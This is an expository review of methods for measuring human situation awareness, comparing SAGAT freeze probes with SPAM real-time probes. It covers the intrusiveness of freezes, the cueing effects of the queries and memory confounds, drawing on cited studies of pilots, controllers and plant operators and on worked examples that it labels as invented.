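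In equivalence testing, the researcher chooses a margin Δ, the smallest effect that would matter, before collecting any data. She then assumes that freezes change performance by at least Δ, rather than not at all, and has to collect enough evidence to reject that assumption. The standard procedure uses two one-sided tests. The first has to reject the hypothesis that freezes lower performance by Δ or more, and the second has to reject the hypothesis that they raise it by Δ or more. Passing both at the 5% level is the same as having a 90% confidence interval that lies entirely between −Δ and +Δ.

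The invented pilots lose about half their fights. Suppose the researcher decides that a change of 10 percentage points in the loss rate would matter. She runs 30 trials with freezes and 30 without, and the pilots lose one more fight with freezes, a difference of about 3 points. The difference isn't statistically significant, but its 90% confidence interval runs from about −18 to +25 points, far beyond the 10-point margin on both sides. So she can't claim equivalence, and she doesn't yet know whether freezes change the loss rate enough to matter.

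She would need about 430 trials in each condition to have an 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence within 10 points, assuming that freezes truly have no effect. She could use fewer if she compared pilots with themselves or chose a less noisy outcome than winning or losing. Still, the gap between 30 and 430 gives some idea of how much harder it is to show that freezes are harmless than to fail to find harm.

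If the researcher cares only about harm, she can run just one of the two tests, checking that freezes do not lower performance by more than the margin. This non-inferiority test needs fewer trials, but it would not detect whether freezes improve performance, which could also distort a study.

Choosing the margin is hard, and it can't be derived from statistics. An engineer who expects a new display to reduce losses by 30 points can tolerate more disturbance than one looking for a difference of 5 points. The researcher also has to choose the margin before seeing the results, since anyone can find one wide enough to fit them afterward.

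An engineer comparing two displays, though, may need to test whether freezes affect performance more on one display than on the other, rather than test their average effect. If freezes lower pilots' scores by 5 points on both displays, the difference between the displays is unchanged. But suppose the new display makes it easy to find the enemy again after a pause and the old one does not. The new display will then look better in an experiment with freezes than it would in a real fight, which has no pauses.

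To check for this, the engineer has to test both displays with and without freezes and see whether the difference between the displays changes. With the same number of trials, the standard error of that change is twice that of the average effect of freezing, so measuring it as precisely takes about four times as many trials. Endsley's advice to run half the trials without freezes makes the comparison possible, but a study of ordinary size could detect only a large distortion.

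Following that advice also lets the engineer take her performance figures from the trials without freezes and her SA scores from the others. Freezes then cannot directly affect the performance figures, although the pilots may still expect a freeze and may carry over what they learned from earlier questions.

### What reviewers mean by "intrusive"

Reviewers disagree about whether SAGAT is intrusive. Moens and colleagues concluded that the reviewers probably mean different things by the word. Those who looked at performance and workload tended to call the method non-intrusive. Others were more concerned with whether a freeze alters SA itself or disrupts safety-critical work in real settings, so both groups can be right about the studies they looked at.

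Freezing a task is most clearly intrusive in live work, where it can be dangerous. When an experimenter freezes a simulator, the aircraft stop too and the controller returns to the same traffic she left, so simulator studies cannot show that a freeze would be safe in live work. If someone turned off a real controller's radar for two minutes, the aircraft would keep flying, and at 480 knots each would cover 16 nautical miles before she saw it again. A reviewer who wants to measure the situation awareness of nurses on a ward therefore has good reason to call the method intrusive, even if it has never lowered a score in a simulator.

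Participants can also find the freezes annoying. Moens and colleagues cite complaints about the disruption even where freezes posed no safety risk, and note that this may make people less willing to accept the method. These complaints are consistent with the performance results, since people can resent an interruption and still perform as well afterward. But volunteers who dislike the freezes may give careless answers or decline to come back, which would make the SA scores less reliable even if their flying is unaffected.

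Findings on whether SPAM is less intrusive than SAGAT vary for similar reasons. Moens and colleagues mention a construction study that found it less intrusive, whereas Endsley's review suggests the opposite. A site worker may well find answering a question while looking around less bothersome than stopping completely, but it could still slow him down more because the work continues while he answers.

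Performance data are least useful for deciding whether freezes alter SA itself, because a query can change what a pilot notices without changing who wins the fight. This question was closer to Sarter and Woods's concern. Moens and colleagues consider concerns about intrusiveness only partly resolved, and call for more research on whether SAGAT and similar techniques change the awareness they measure.

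## Do the questions change what people notice and know?

Even when a freeze leaves a controller's performance unchanged, the questions may have changed what she knows. A question can act as a retrieval cue, reminding her of something she had stored but was not thinking about. If asked whether any aircraft is off its assigned altitude, she may remember one that she noticed two minutes ago and then forgot. A question can also prompt a new inference. If she remembers where two aircraft were and which way they were heading, she can work out during the freeze that they will meet. The experimenter then credits her with projection, although she had not worked this out while the traffic was moving. The FAA procedure may have made this easier, because controllers marked the aircraft on a map before answering questions about them, and a conflict is easier to spot on a still map with no radio calls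 to deal with.

The question can also redirect her attention once the task resumes, as with the controller who starts watching the weather because a query mentioned it, but this affects only her later answers.

### Sarter and Woods's objection

Sarter and Woods were worried about inflated scores, but they also argued that a pilot's answers show only what he can produce when a researcher asks, not what he himself would have considered important. *A Review of Situation Awareness Literature Relevant to Pilot Surveillance Functions* (Uhlarik and Comerford, 2002) describes their argument.

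Suppose a pilot in a simulator is descending towards an airport in the mountains. He knows his altitude and has seen on the chart that the ridge ahead is higher, but he is busy with the radio and has not connected the two facts. If the experimenter freezes the simulation and asks whether his present course is clear of terrain, the question will probably lead him to connect them and say no, and the experimenter will mark him as aware of the danger. In a real cockpit, without the question, he might have flown into the ridge. Testing more pilots would not solve the problem, because they would all be asked the same question.

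How serious this is depends partly on what awareness means. Uhlarik and Comerford report that the psychologist Christopher Wickens counted as SA both what the pilot has in working memory and the relevant information he can call to mind. On that view, a pilot who remembers the ridge when asked had some awareness of it. Adams, Tenney and Pew, whose theory Uhlarik and Comerford also review, distinguish explicit focus (roughly, what the pilot is thinking about now) from implicit focus (the wider knowledge that the situation has activated). A question about terrain can move the ridge from implicit to explicit focus. But the pilot's safety depends on whether he thinks of the ridge in time without being asked, and his answer can't show whether he would have.

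Some questions give away much less than others. Asking the controller to mark every aircraft on a blank map reminds her only that there are aircraft. Asking which pairs will lose separation reminds her to look for conflicts, and asking whether two named aircraft will conflict also tells her which pair to check.

### Cueing can favour the wrong display

If cueing raised every score by the same amount, an engineer comparing two displays could ignore it. Unfortunately, the amount depends on how many people already knew the answer and on how easily the others can work it out. Let k be the proportion of operators who have the answer in mind when the simulation stops, and c the proportion of the rest who can retrieve it or work it out once asked. Leaving lucky guesses aside, the expected score is

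score = k + (1 − k)c

Here are some invented figures for a question about which aircraft will conflict:

| Display | Already knew (k) | Worked it out when asked, among the rest (c) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 40% | 50% | 70% |
| New A | 60% | 50% | 80% |
| New B | 40% | 80% | 88% |

Display A makes conflicts stand out, so 20% more of the controllers notice them in time, but the score reflects only half of that gain. Display B prints headings in an easily remembered form, so more controllers can work out the conflict when asked, but controllers using it notice no more conflicts than before. Display B still gets the best score, so an engineer who relied on the score would choose it.

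Timing the answers, as SAVANT does, would be only a partial remedy, since a good controller can work out a simple conflict very quickly.

### Endsley's reply

Endsley replies that operators can't prepare for the queries because their timing is random and they cover a wide range of topics. *Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT)* explains that some queries at each stop concern matters that are secondary at that moment, so that operators don't return to work focused on whatever the experimenter thinks is urgent.

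This is a good answer to the objection that operators prepare for the questions, but it does not address the case of the pilot and the ridge. He had not prepared, and an unexpected question prompted him as well as an expected one would have.

This reply only partly answers the concern about attention. According to the same guide, selecting queries at random does not always stop a controller's attention from shifting when the exercise resumes, and some queries are not random. In the version for air traffic controllers, every freeze begins with a query about where the aircraft are. That query probably does little harm, because controllers watch positions anyway.

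Participants also learn what kinds of questions to expect. Moens and colleagues recommend three to five training trials and about 10 to 15 queries per freeze. Even with one freeze per trial, a participant will answer 30 to 75 questions before the experimenter records anything, enough to get a fair idea of what is on the list. If most of the learning happens in training, it has the advantage of affecting both displays about equally. But the scores then describe controllers who know what the experimenter expects them to keep track of, and the controllers who eventually use the display won't have had that training.

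Spreading the questions evenly can also distort attention, because experts attend to some things more than others. In an experiment by Means and colleagues, cited in the SAGAT guide, controllers recalled twice as much flight data about "hot" aircraft, those they were actively controlling, as about "cold" ones. Gronlund and colleagues, also cited in the guide, suggested that remembering details of cold aircraft may even be a sign of poorer awareness. If so, a controller who responds to a wide range of queries by watching every aircraft equally could score better while doing her job less sensibly.

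### What happened when the questions were irrelevant

McGowan and Banbury (2004) tried to separate the effect of the questions from the effect of the interruption. They adapted a hazard perception test, in which people watch traffic filmed from a driver's point of view and respond when they see a hazard developing. How well people anticipate the hazards is a measure of awareness built into the task. The clips lasted 20 to 25 seconds, and the interruptions lasted 10. Questions relevant to the task improved performance, and irrelevant questions harmed it.

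The content of the questions mattered enough to change the effect of the interruption from harmful to helpful. If the interruption had only broken people's concentration, its effect should have been much the same whatever the experimenters asked.

The result supports Endsley's explanation that freezes do so little damage because her queries keep people thinking about the task. But if relevant questions help people anticipate hazards, they also change people's awareness, as Sarter and Woods objected they would. Most SAGAT queries are relevant to the task, so the most likely distortion is that operators become more aware than they would have been without them.

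Endsley does not think the experiment counts against SAGAT, because the task was too short and artificial. She has a point, since the interruption lasted 40 to 50% as long as the clip itself, whereas a two-minute freeze is 10% as long as a 20-minute flight. The clips also ended long before she would allow a first freeze. People watching a film have no plans of their own to return to, so a question may influence them more than it would a pilot in the middle of an attack.

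For these reasons, the experiment is a poor guide to how large the effect would be in a realistic simulation. It is still good evidence that a question can change what people anticipate in the seconds after it, and a longer task does not obviously prevent that. Because the experiment used short clips, it can't show whether the benefit would fade within a minute and hardly matter in a 45-minute session, or persist because the operator has started checking something she used to ignore.

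### Should experts choose the moment?

An operator can also learn something from the timing of a freeze. Lau, Jamieson and Skraaning (2016), who study the monitoring of process plants, favour freezing the simulation at moments that experts judge important. Endsley objects that operators will realise a freeze means something important is going on, which is why she advises random timing.

Suppose something is going wrong in a simulated plant 10% of the time. If the freezes are random, the chance that something is wrong during a freeze is also 10%, so the operator learns nothing from the freeze itself. If the experimenter times four out of five freezes to coincide with disturbances, an operator who has noticed the pattern can infer from the freeze alone that there is an 80% chance of trouble. She will then be more willing to say that a pressure has changed, and she will probably check her displays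 more carefully when they come back.

Signal detection scoring can partly correct for the first of these reactions, because d′ separates what people know from their readiness to report changes, but it can't correct for the extra searching.

But random timing requires many more freezes. To collect 30 answers to one query during disturbances, the experimenter needs about 300 random freezes, even if every freeze includes that query. If four out of five freezes are timed to disturbances, she needs about 38. Licensed reactor operators are scarce and a full-scale simulator is costly to run, so a study with 300 freezes may never happen. Most of the random freezes would also fall in quiet periods, when an operator can often answer correctly by assuming that nothing has changed.

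As a compromise, the experimenter can keep the timing random but make freezes more likely during disturbances. If the simulation freezes three times as often per minute when something is wrong, a quarter of the freezes will fall in disturbances. The experimenter then needs about 120 freezes instead of 300, and an operator who works out the pattern can infer only a 25% chance that something is wrong when a freeze occurs. Alternatively, the experimenter can freeze the simulation once per person, at a moment the experts choose, so that nobody can learn the pattern. That takes far more participants, and a single interruption may still make some of them suspicious.

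Moens and colleagues recommend random freezes. That seems right for most studies, because a display that helps people only after a hint is of little use. When disturbances are rare and the main purpose is to study awareness during them, the compromise looks better than having almost no data.

### Thinking aloud and explaining

Psychologists had a similar argument about verbal reports, in which people talk about their thoughts while they work on a problem. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon proposed in 1980 that the effect of reporting on thinking depends on what the experimenter asks for. People who say whatever is already in mind should think much as they would in silence, perhaps a little more slowly. Having to explain their thoughts, or describe particular kinds of information, can change how they solve the problem, because they must come up with material they would not otherwise have produced.

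Some SA researchers were more suspicious of thinking aloud. Uhlarik and Comerford report that Endsley and Martin Fracker thought such methods might lead people to attend to information they would normally ignore. Endsley also thought they might add to mental workload.

Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) tested the distinction in a meta-analysis of studies that compared people giving verbal reports with people working silently. On average, thinking aloud had no detectable effect on performance. Instructions to explain or describe changed performance, generally for the better. Both kinds of report tended to slow people down. Ericsson was testing his own theory, so independent checks would be welcome.

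Freeze queries fall somewhere between the two. A pilot asked "What is your altitude?" may well have the answer in mind and can report it without adding much. "Which enemy aircraft is the greatest threat?" may force him to make a comparison he had been putting off, which is closer to explaining. Ericsson and Simon's theory therefore suggests that queries about comprehension and projection, which engineers often care about most, will alter awareness more than queries about perception.

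Even the altitude query differs from thinking aloud, because the experimenter chooses the subject of every query, whereas a person thinking aloud chooses what to mention. The reassuring results for thinking aloud therefore may not extend to freeze probes. But the slowing that comes with verbal reports is less of a problem during a freeze, because the traffic has stopped too.

### A test using the random queries

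Moens and colleagues want more research on whether SAGAT alters SA itself, and researchers already have data that could help to settle the question. Because the computer picks queries at random, some controllers get the weather query at both the first and second freezes, and others only at the second. If being asked about the weather makes people watch it, the controllers who got the query twice should answer it better at the second freeze.

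In the invented study described earlier, twelve controllers each worked five sessions on each of two displays, and each freeze had room for 10 of the 30 queries. The second freezes would produce 1,200 answers, about 400 of them to queries also asked at the first freeze. If the answers were independent, the difference in accuracy between those 400 answers and the other 800 would have a standard error of about 3 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a difference of 10 points.

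However, most of the controllers would have seen most of the queries in training or in earlier sessions, so the difference would be smaller than the true effect of a first exposure. Using only each controller's first session would reduce that problem, but would leave 120 answers and a standard error of about 10 points. A better design would withhold a few queries from training and introduce them to different controllers at different times.

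This test would detect redirected attention, but it would not show how much a question had helped the controller answer it. For that, the experimenter needs evidence of her awareness before the question, such as a record of what she had already done. If she names a conflicting pair of aircraft during the freeze and had already turned one of them, she clearly knew about the conflict. If she had done nothing, she may have been waiting for a better moment, or she may have noticed the conflict only when asked. Letting the simulation continue would not show which, because by then she has heard the question.

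## Does a freeze probe measure awareness or memory?

Although the questions in a freeze can make an operator seem more aware than she was, blanking the displays can make her seem less aware. An air traffic controller's radar shows each aircraft's altitude beside its symbol. She can check it in about a second, so she may not bother to remember it. If the experimenter then blanks the screen and asks for the altitude, she gets it wrong. The experimenter records a gap in her awareness, even though she could have looked up the altitude whenever she needed it while the traffic was moving.

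If the screen stayed on, though, a controller who had overlooked an aircraft could still read its altitude off the radar and answer correctly.

The memory objection has two versions. An operator might forget a fact during the freeze, or she might never have stored it because she could always look it up. Much of the evidence offered in SAGAT's defence concerns forgetting, so it doesn't address the case of the controller in the example, who never stored the altitude.

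### Knowing where to look

Chiappe, Strybel and Vu (2015), in *A Situated Approach to the Understanding of Dynamic Situations*, would count the controller as aware of the altitude. They recognise two kinds of SA. In one, the operator remembers the information itself. In the other, she leaves it on the display (they call this offloading) but remembers where it is and can get to it quickly. They say the three-level model includes only the first kind, and they discuss SPAM, which leaves the displays visible, as a way to assess operators who rely on both.

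*A Situated Approach to Situation Awareness (SA)*, a summary by CHAAT, a research centre at California State University, Long Beach, describes such an operator as storing a general outline of which objects are around her and where they are. Keeping a detailed picture up to date takes effort, and the display already provides one.

Being able to find the information quickly matters, but it isn't enough. Every trained controller knows that the altitude is beside the aircraft's symbol, including one who has ignored that aircraft for ten minutes. If knowing where to look were enough, a controller would be aware of everything on her screen. So a plausible version of the situated account must also require that she looks when it matters. As with the pilot and the ridge, this is hard to measure because asking her about the altitude prompts her to look.

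Endsley argued in *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* (2015) that critics of her model had misunderstood it. She responded to the situated account by arguing that people doing time-critical work need an integrated picture already in mind.

Some rough arithmetic supports her. Suppose a controller has 12 aircraft and remembers only where they are. Looking up the altitude, heading and speed of each takes 36 readings, or 18 seconds at half a second per reading. In that time, two aircraft flying towards each other at 480 knots each get almost five nautical miles closer, which is about the required separation. The controller would still have to work out which of the 66 possible pairs were in danger. The screen doesn't show this unless the radar has an automatic conflict alert.

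Her reply is therefore convincing for comprehension and projection, but less so for single readings. Wickens (2015), in *Situation Awareness*, connects the distinction between long-term and working memory to how fast the situation changes. If an aircraft will cruise at the same altitude for half an hour, that altitude is worth remembering. The altitude of a climbing aircraft is out of date within seconds, so a good controller would look again rather than rely on memory. Asking for its exact altitude mostly penalises controllers for this sensible habit. Asking whether it will climb through another aircraft's level is a better test of what a controller needs to know.

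### Do the answers fade during a freeze?

In an experiment that Endsley reported in 1990, pilots answered queries equally well up to about six minutes into a freeze. People keep information in working memory for only about 20 to 30 seconds unless they rehearse it, so pilots who held their answers only in working memory should have done much worse on late queries. In her 1995 article, Endsley concluded that the query technique does not suffer from the limits of human memory.

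The result is good evidence that answers do not become gradually less accurate over several minutes, but weaker evidence about the first half-minute, when working memory should lose the most.

Suppose pilots know 70% of the answers when the simulation stops. They retain 50% of all the answers but gradually forget the other 20%, losing half of what remains every 14 seconds. Accuracy would drop to about 51% after one minute and then hardly change. Average accuracy over the first minute would be about 56%, so an experimenter comparing the first minute with later ones would see a drop of only about 6 percentage points. With 60 answers from each period, the standard error of that difference is about 9 points, so she could easily conclude that the pilots had forgotten nothing. To detect the loss, she would need many answers from the first few seconds.

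A flat curve also can't show how much information the pilots never committed to memory. If a pilot relied on the gauge instead of remembering his fuel level, he won't be able to report it after ten seconds or after six minutes.

### Why memory might favour experts

Endsley explains the lack of fading with a theory that working memory is the part of long-term memory that is currently active. On this theory, a veteran who sees two enemy fighters split up recognises a pincer attack. This activates knowledge he already has, and he remembers the positions of the fighters as part of the attack. If the screen goes blank, he can still recall the attack and work back to the positions. In 1995, Ericsson and Walter Kintsch made a related proposal that skilled people learn to store new information in long-term memory in a form they can retrieve quickly.

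A novice who doesn't recognise the attack has to remember two separate positions, and will probably forget them sooner. This can bias studies that compare experts with novices. Suppose both know 70% of the answers at the moment of the freeze, but the novices forget enough before answering to score 15 points lower. The experimenter will report that the experts were more aware, when they were only better at remembering. Similarly, if an engineer tests a new radar display on students, a layout that is easy to remember might raise their scores a great deal but make little difference to working controllers.

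But forgetting is a problem on the job as well as in the test. A novice who forgets the situation within 30 seconds of a freeze may also forget it when he looks down to write something. Jones and Endsley found in 1996 that forgetting accounted for about 9% of errors in situation awareness. A measure unaffected by memory would miss those errors.

### Do people with better memories score higher?

If a freeze probe mainly tested memory, people who do well on other memory tests should also do well on it. Researchers have checked this with two kinds of memory test, and the results seem to depend on which kind they used.

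In a simple span test, a person repeats back a list, such as a string of digits. Endsley's 2021 review lists three studies that found no relation between simple span and situation awareness scores: Endsley and Bolstad (1994), Sulistyawati and colleagues (2011), and Jipp and Ackerman (2016). In a complex span test, the person remembers a list while doing something else, such as checking sums between one item and the next. This also requires control of attention. Durso and colleagues (2006) and Cak and colleagues (2019) used complex span and found a relation.

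A pilot, like someone doing a complex span task, has to keep several things in mind while doing something else, so people who are good at complex span may really be more aware of what is going on. The complex span results therefore don't prove that freeze probes measure memory. The simple span results are better evidence for SAGAT, because they suggest that being good at remembering lists does not by itself raise the score.

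However, the simple span evidence may be less clear than it looks. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of working memory training on situation awareness*, cite the same study by Sulistyawati and colleagues as showing that pilots' perception scores were closely related to spatial working memory and spatial reasoning. The two descriptions could both be accurate, since someone can be good at remembering positions and ordinary at remembering digits. But a pilot needs to remember positions, so the lack of a relation with digit span would then be weak evidence about the memory that matters most in a freeze.

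Small studies can also miss a real relation, especially if the SA scores are noisy. Moens and colleagues mention a study of nursing students in which SAGAT's internal consistency, the degree to which answers to different queries rise and fall together, ranged from .37 to .72 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Suppose the reliability of the SA score is .5, that of the memory test is .8, and the true correlation between awareness and memory is .4. Noise multiplies the true correlation by √(0.5 × 0.8), or about 0.63, so the expected observed correlation is only about .25. Researchers would need around 120 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and few studies of fighter pilots are that large.

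Moens and colleagues report no support for a link between SAGAT scores and working memory, but they rely on one earlier meta-analysis for this. Given the complex span results, "mixed" is a more accurate description of the evidence.

### Covering the screen

The correlation studies don't show whether a good memory helps people understand the situation or only helps them answer questions about it once the screen is blank. Gonzalez and Wimisberg (2007), in *Situation Awareness in Dynamic Decision Making*, came closer to separating these two possibilities by asking the same questions with the display covered and with it visible.

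Thirty-six volunteers ran a simulated water plant with 23 tanks. Each tank had two pumps, but only five pumps could run at once, and operators had to move water through the tanks to meet a series of deadlines. Each person ran the plant 18 times over three days, and each run had two random two-minute freezes. Seventeen people answered questions during the freezes with the display covered, and 19 answered with it visible. All 36 had taken a complex span test, in which they judged whether rotated letters were mirror images while remembering which way each letter pointed.

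Covering the display lowered the average score from 57% to 39%, but the effect varied a great deal between levels:

| Level of query | Display visible | Display covered |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 75% | 42% |
| Comprehension | 43% | 33% |
| Projection | 46% | 44% |

This is roughly what one would expect if people rely on the screen for individual readings instead of memorizing them. Once the display was covered, they could no longer say which pumps were running, but they could predict how much water they would miss about as well as before.

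However, the projection result doesn't show that projection queries in general are free of the memory problem. Every run used the same scenario, so a participant could answer "How many total gallons of water will you miss in this trial?" from her results in earlier runs. Her answer might be right even if she had no idea what was happening in the tanks at that moment.

The perception scores also count somewhat against the situated account. People who could see the whole display while the simulation was paused still got a quarter of the perception queries wrong. They were beginners who had been told to treat the queries as secondary, but the result shows that people don't always find information that is on the screen.

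The memory test predicted SA scores when the display was covered (a correlation of about .66) but not when it was visible (about .22, not statistically significant). Gonzalez and Wimisberg concluded that blanking the screen makes the answers depend on working memory. When Endsley summarised the paper in her 2021 review, she left out this result, which is the part of the experiment most relevant to the objection.

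The evidence for a difference between the two conditions is weaker than those correlations suggest. One correlation can be significant and the other not, even when the two don't reliably differ. Gonzalez and Wimisberg tested whether the display changed the effect of memory and found no significant change, though overlap between the predictors made this a poor test. A simpler comparison of the two correlations also found no significant difference. With groups this small, a gap that large would arise about one time in eight even if the true correlations were equal.

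Even a reliable difference would need careful interpretation, because people who can see the display can answer by reading it, so their scores partly measure how well they read the screen. A good memory might have made people in both groups more aware, but affected the scores only when the display was covered. Researchers could test this by checking whether people with better memories also ran the plant better when nobody was asking them questions.

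Memory mattered less with practice. Across the 18 runs, the correlation between the memory test and SA scores declined, and scores improved in the covered group but not in the visible one. This fits the theory that experience lets people rely on long-term memory instead. It also suggests training participants well before the experiment starts, so that a freeze is less likely to test their memory. But controllers never see exactly the same traffic 18 times, so the importance of memory may decline more slowly in their work than it did in this experiment.

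### Does memory training raise the score?

Correlations can't show whether better memory causes better SA scores, because people with good memories may differ in other ways. Zhou and colleagues tried to change people's memory directly.

They tested 38 young Air Force participants in a flight simulator before and after two weeks of training. Twenty of them practised the dual N-back task, in which a person watches squares appear in a grid while listening to spoken numbers, and responds whenever a position or number matches the one N steps earlier. N increases as the person improves. This group practised for 40 minutes a day, six days a week, for a total of eight hours. The other 18 did a control task.

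SAGAT scores rose sharply in the training group but did not change significantly in the control group. Random assignment makes this better evidence of cause and effect than the span studies, but the training may not have worked through memory alone. The training group's scores on a test of abstract reasoning also rose, so the training might have improved reasoning or made people try harder on tests.

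The freezes are also a problem. They came at six preset points, after each part of the flight examination, and participants turned away from the instruments to answer 38 questions on paper. After the first flight, they could probably guess when the freezes would come in the second and what they would have to remember. Someone with a better working memory could make more use of this by memorising instrument readings as each part ended.

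The size of the effect is surprising too. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that other studies have failed to find that working memory training transfers to other tasks, and suggest those studies may have had too few participants or too little training. But 38 people is not many either, so another team should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the result.

Even if the result holds up, it would not show that SAGAT is a bad measure. Zhou and colleagues take it to mean that training improved awareness, but a critic could say the training improved people's ability to remember answers. A better experiment would test both groups after training, covering the displays for only half the queries, and compare how well they fly without freezes. If the trained group gained only on covered queries and flew no better, the critic would probably be right.

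### Identifying the aircraft without testing memory

A query can also test memory unintentionally because of how it refers to things. In Loft and colleagues (2018), people tracked the vessels around a simulated submarine, and the freeze queries identified each vessel by its contact number rather than its position on a map. An operator might know that the fishing boat to the northeast is getting closer but not remember that it is contact 14, so she can't use what she knows to answer "Is contact 14 getting closer?"

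Ignoring lucky guesses, her expected score on such a query is the chance that she knows the fact multiplied by the chance that she remembers which vessel the number refers to, provided the two are independent. If these chances are 80% and 60%, her expected score is 48%. Suppose an engineer then prints the contact numbers in larger type, so that she remembers 75% of them. Her expected score rises to 60%, and the engineer may report a 12-point gain in awareness even though she knows no more about where the vessels are going.

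One remedy is to show a map and ask about a vessel at a marked position. As with the FAA controllers, a map showing every vessel may help her work out things she hadn't noticed. Showing only the vessel in question reveals less, but it still reminds her that the vessel exists. A separate query on a blank map therefore has to come before all the others, to test whether she knew that.

Sometimes remembering the identifier is part of the job. An air traffic controller needs an aircraft's callsign to speak to its pilot, and if she has to search for it in an emergency, the delay could matter. The task analysis should show whether operators need to remember the identifier. If they do, researchers can ask for it in a separate query and leave it out of the others.

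### Knowledge that people cannot report

A person may also be able to use knowledge that she can't report. In his 1997 research on driving, Leo Gugerty distinguished explicit knowledge, which researchers measure by asking people what they remember, from implicit knowledge, which they infer from what people do. A driver might move away from a car in her blind spot but be unable to report the car, so a freeze probe would mark her as unaware of it.

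Gonzalez and Wimisberg suggest that something like this might explain why projection scores did not improve over three days of practice. Participants may have learned to recognise patterns in the flow of water without being able to turn them into rules for predicting it. This is only a possibility, because the researchers did not ask participants to describe what they had learned, and their analysis covered SA scores rather than how well people ran the plant. Participants may instead have got no better at predicting.

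Showing that someone has implicit knowledge is difficult, because a badly designed question can also produce a poor answer. A driver who isn't sure there was a car beside her may say "no" even if she vaguely sensed one on her left. A fairer test would make the question and the action equally demanding. On half the trials, chosen at random, the simulation freezes and the driver must say whether the car was on her left or right, guessing if necessary. On the other half, an obstacle appears and she must swerve left or right. If drivers name the correct side 75% of the time but swerve away from the car 90% of the time, they seem to know more than they can report.

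The experimenter would also have to keep the drivers from checking their mirrors after the obstacle appeared. Otherwise, they might swerve the right way because they had just looked, not because they already knew where the car was.

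## What happens when people are questioned without a pause?

Researchers who worry that a freeze probe tests memory can leave the screen on and let the task keep running. Francis Durso and colleagues at the University of Oklahoma did this in the 1990s with the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM). In SPAM, researchers question an operator while she works and time her answers. These questions are called real-time probes.

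Durso, Hackworth and colleagues (1999), in *Situation Awareness As a Predictor of Performance*, tried SPAM on twelve air traffic control instructors at an FAA training centre in Oklahoma City. While directing simulated traffic, the instructors received landline calls. They knew that some would come from an experimenter with a question, and they picked up when they had a moment. The experimenter asked, for example, which of two named flights was lower, or whether two flights would come into conflict, and offered two possible answers. The radar stayed on, the aircraft kept moving, and the instructors could look at anything. The experimenter timed how long they took to answer.

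Later versions often replace the telephone with a "ready" prompt, and the question appears only after the operator accepts. Researchers treat the time from prompt to acceptance as a measure of workload, because a busy person takes longer to accept, and the time from question to answer as the measure of awareness. The instructors in Oklahoma took almost 10 seconds to answer the telephone and another 4 to answer the question.

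### Why speed might measure awareness

With the radar in view, nearly anyone can find the right answer eventually, so accuracy is a weaker measure of awareness than it is in a freeze. Response time can be a better one. A controller who remembers which flight is lower can answer at once, and one who remembers only where the two flights are can check with a glance at each. A controller who has lost track of them has to search some twenty aircraft for two callsigns, which takes longer.

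Durso and his colleagues argue that awareness sometimes consists of knowing where to find a fact. A controller doesn't need to memorise an aircraft's callsign, but she should know where to find it when she has to speak to the pilot. A weakness of this situated account of awareness is that every trained controller knows where to look, even if she has been ignoring the aircraft. Timing her answer may also help reveal this, because she will usually take longer to find the altitude of an aircraft she hasn't been following.

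Durso's team had already studied chess players by questioning them with the position in view. They found that understanding of the current position separated masters and intermediate players from novices, but only questions about the future of the game separated masters from intermediates. Chess suits this kind of question well because the position doesn't change while the player answers, whereas air traffic keeps moving.

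### The cost of answering while the traffic moves

SPAM has a worse record than SAGAT here, with harm to performance or workload in six of the fifteen studies in Endsley's 2021 review.

When 21 novices ran a simplified air traffic simulation, SPAM questions slowed them down. In each 20-minute session, they had to accept new aircraft, guide them to the right exit and keep them apart. With six SPAM questions per session, incoming aircraft waited a combined 3,545 seconds for acceptance, compared with about 2,500 when the questions came only at the end. The novices also issued fewer commands and guided fewer aircraft out correctly, about 31 instead of 33. Violations of the separation rules did not differ reliably. The comparison condition had no interruptions, so this is evidence that SPAM questions hurt performance, but not that they hurt it more than a freeze does.

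In a much more realistic simulation, students training as air traffic controllers also performed worse just after SPAM questions than just before them, and worse than during the same periods of sessions without questions. Their workload ratings rose slightly, but not significantly. The "ready" prompt was supposed to prevent disruption by letting them choose a good moment, but apparently it wasn't enough. Endsley counted kills and losses over whole trials, which could have missed such a brief drop, so the two methods' records may differ partly because researchers measured performance over different periods.

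In three other studies in Endsley's review, a computer presented the probes and participants could choose not to answer. These probes were not intrusive, which makes sense because a question should disrupt a person's work very little if she can ignore it when she is busy. But the experimenter then has no answers from many of the moments when awareness is most likely to fail.

### Missing the busy moments

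In one study that Endsley reviewed, expert submariners took up to about 20 seconds to accept a probe, and they took longer when their awareness was poor. In two studies, participants left between 5% and 16% of prompts or probes unanswered.

Suppose a controller is busy 40% of the time. She would answer 80% of questions correctly in quiet periods and 50% in busy ones, for an overall score of 68%. A new display raises her accuracy in busy periods to 70% and makes no difference in quiet ones, so her true overall score rises to 76%. Here are the scores the experimenter would record if she answered immediately, skipped some probes or postponed them (the figures are invented):

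| How she handles probes in busy periods | Old display | New display | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers all of them at once | 68% | 76% | 8 points |
| Never answers 16% of all probes, all of them in busy periods | 71% | 77% | 6 points |
| Postpones every one until a quiet period | 80% | 80% | None |

Measurements understate an improvement when people leave probes unanswered, and can miss it entirely when people postpone them. The same bias affects response times, because people who wait for a quiet moment can usually answer faster. A freeze avoids the problem because the operator can't postpone the freeze.

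An experimenter can check for this bias by recording how busy the operator was when the prompt appeared and when she accepted it. If acceptances cluster in quiet periods, the scores measure her awareness during those periods. Discarding late acceptances would increase the bias, since many of them come from prompts that arrived while she was busy.

A delay also changes what the question measures. An experimenter may choose a moment when two aircraft are just beginning to converge, but 20 seconds later the conflict may be obvious on the screen. The controller then answers quickly and correctly, although she might not have noticed the conflict when the prompt arrived.

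### What else affects the response time

The "ready" prompt is supposed to keep workload out of the awareness score, but it can't do so completely. A controller may accept a question and hear a pilot call two seconds later. If she deals with the pilot first, her answer will be slow even if she knew it all along. Moens and colleagues report that SPAM scores correlate with workload, so SPAM may not measure awareness separately from workload.

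Acceptance times are hard to interpret too. The submariners were slower to accept when their awareness was poor, which fits the idea that they were overloaded. But in Oklahoma, the instructors who took longest to answer the telephone had noticed more of the errors Durso's team had planted in an earlier scenario. Durso and colleagues suggest that some controllers concentrate hard on the present traffic and are reluctant to turn away from it. The finding comes from only twelve people and is one of many relationships the team tested, so it may not hold up. Even so, a long wait could mean that a controller is struggling or that she is paying close attention.

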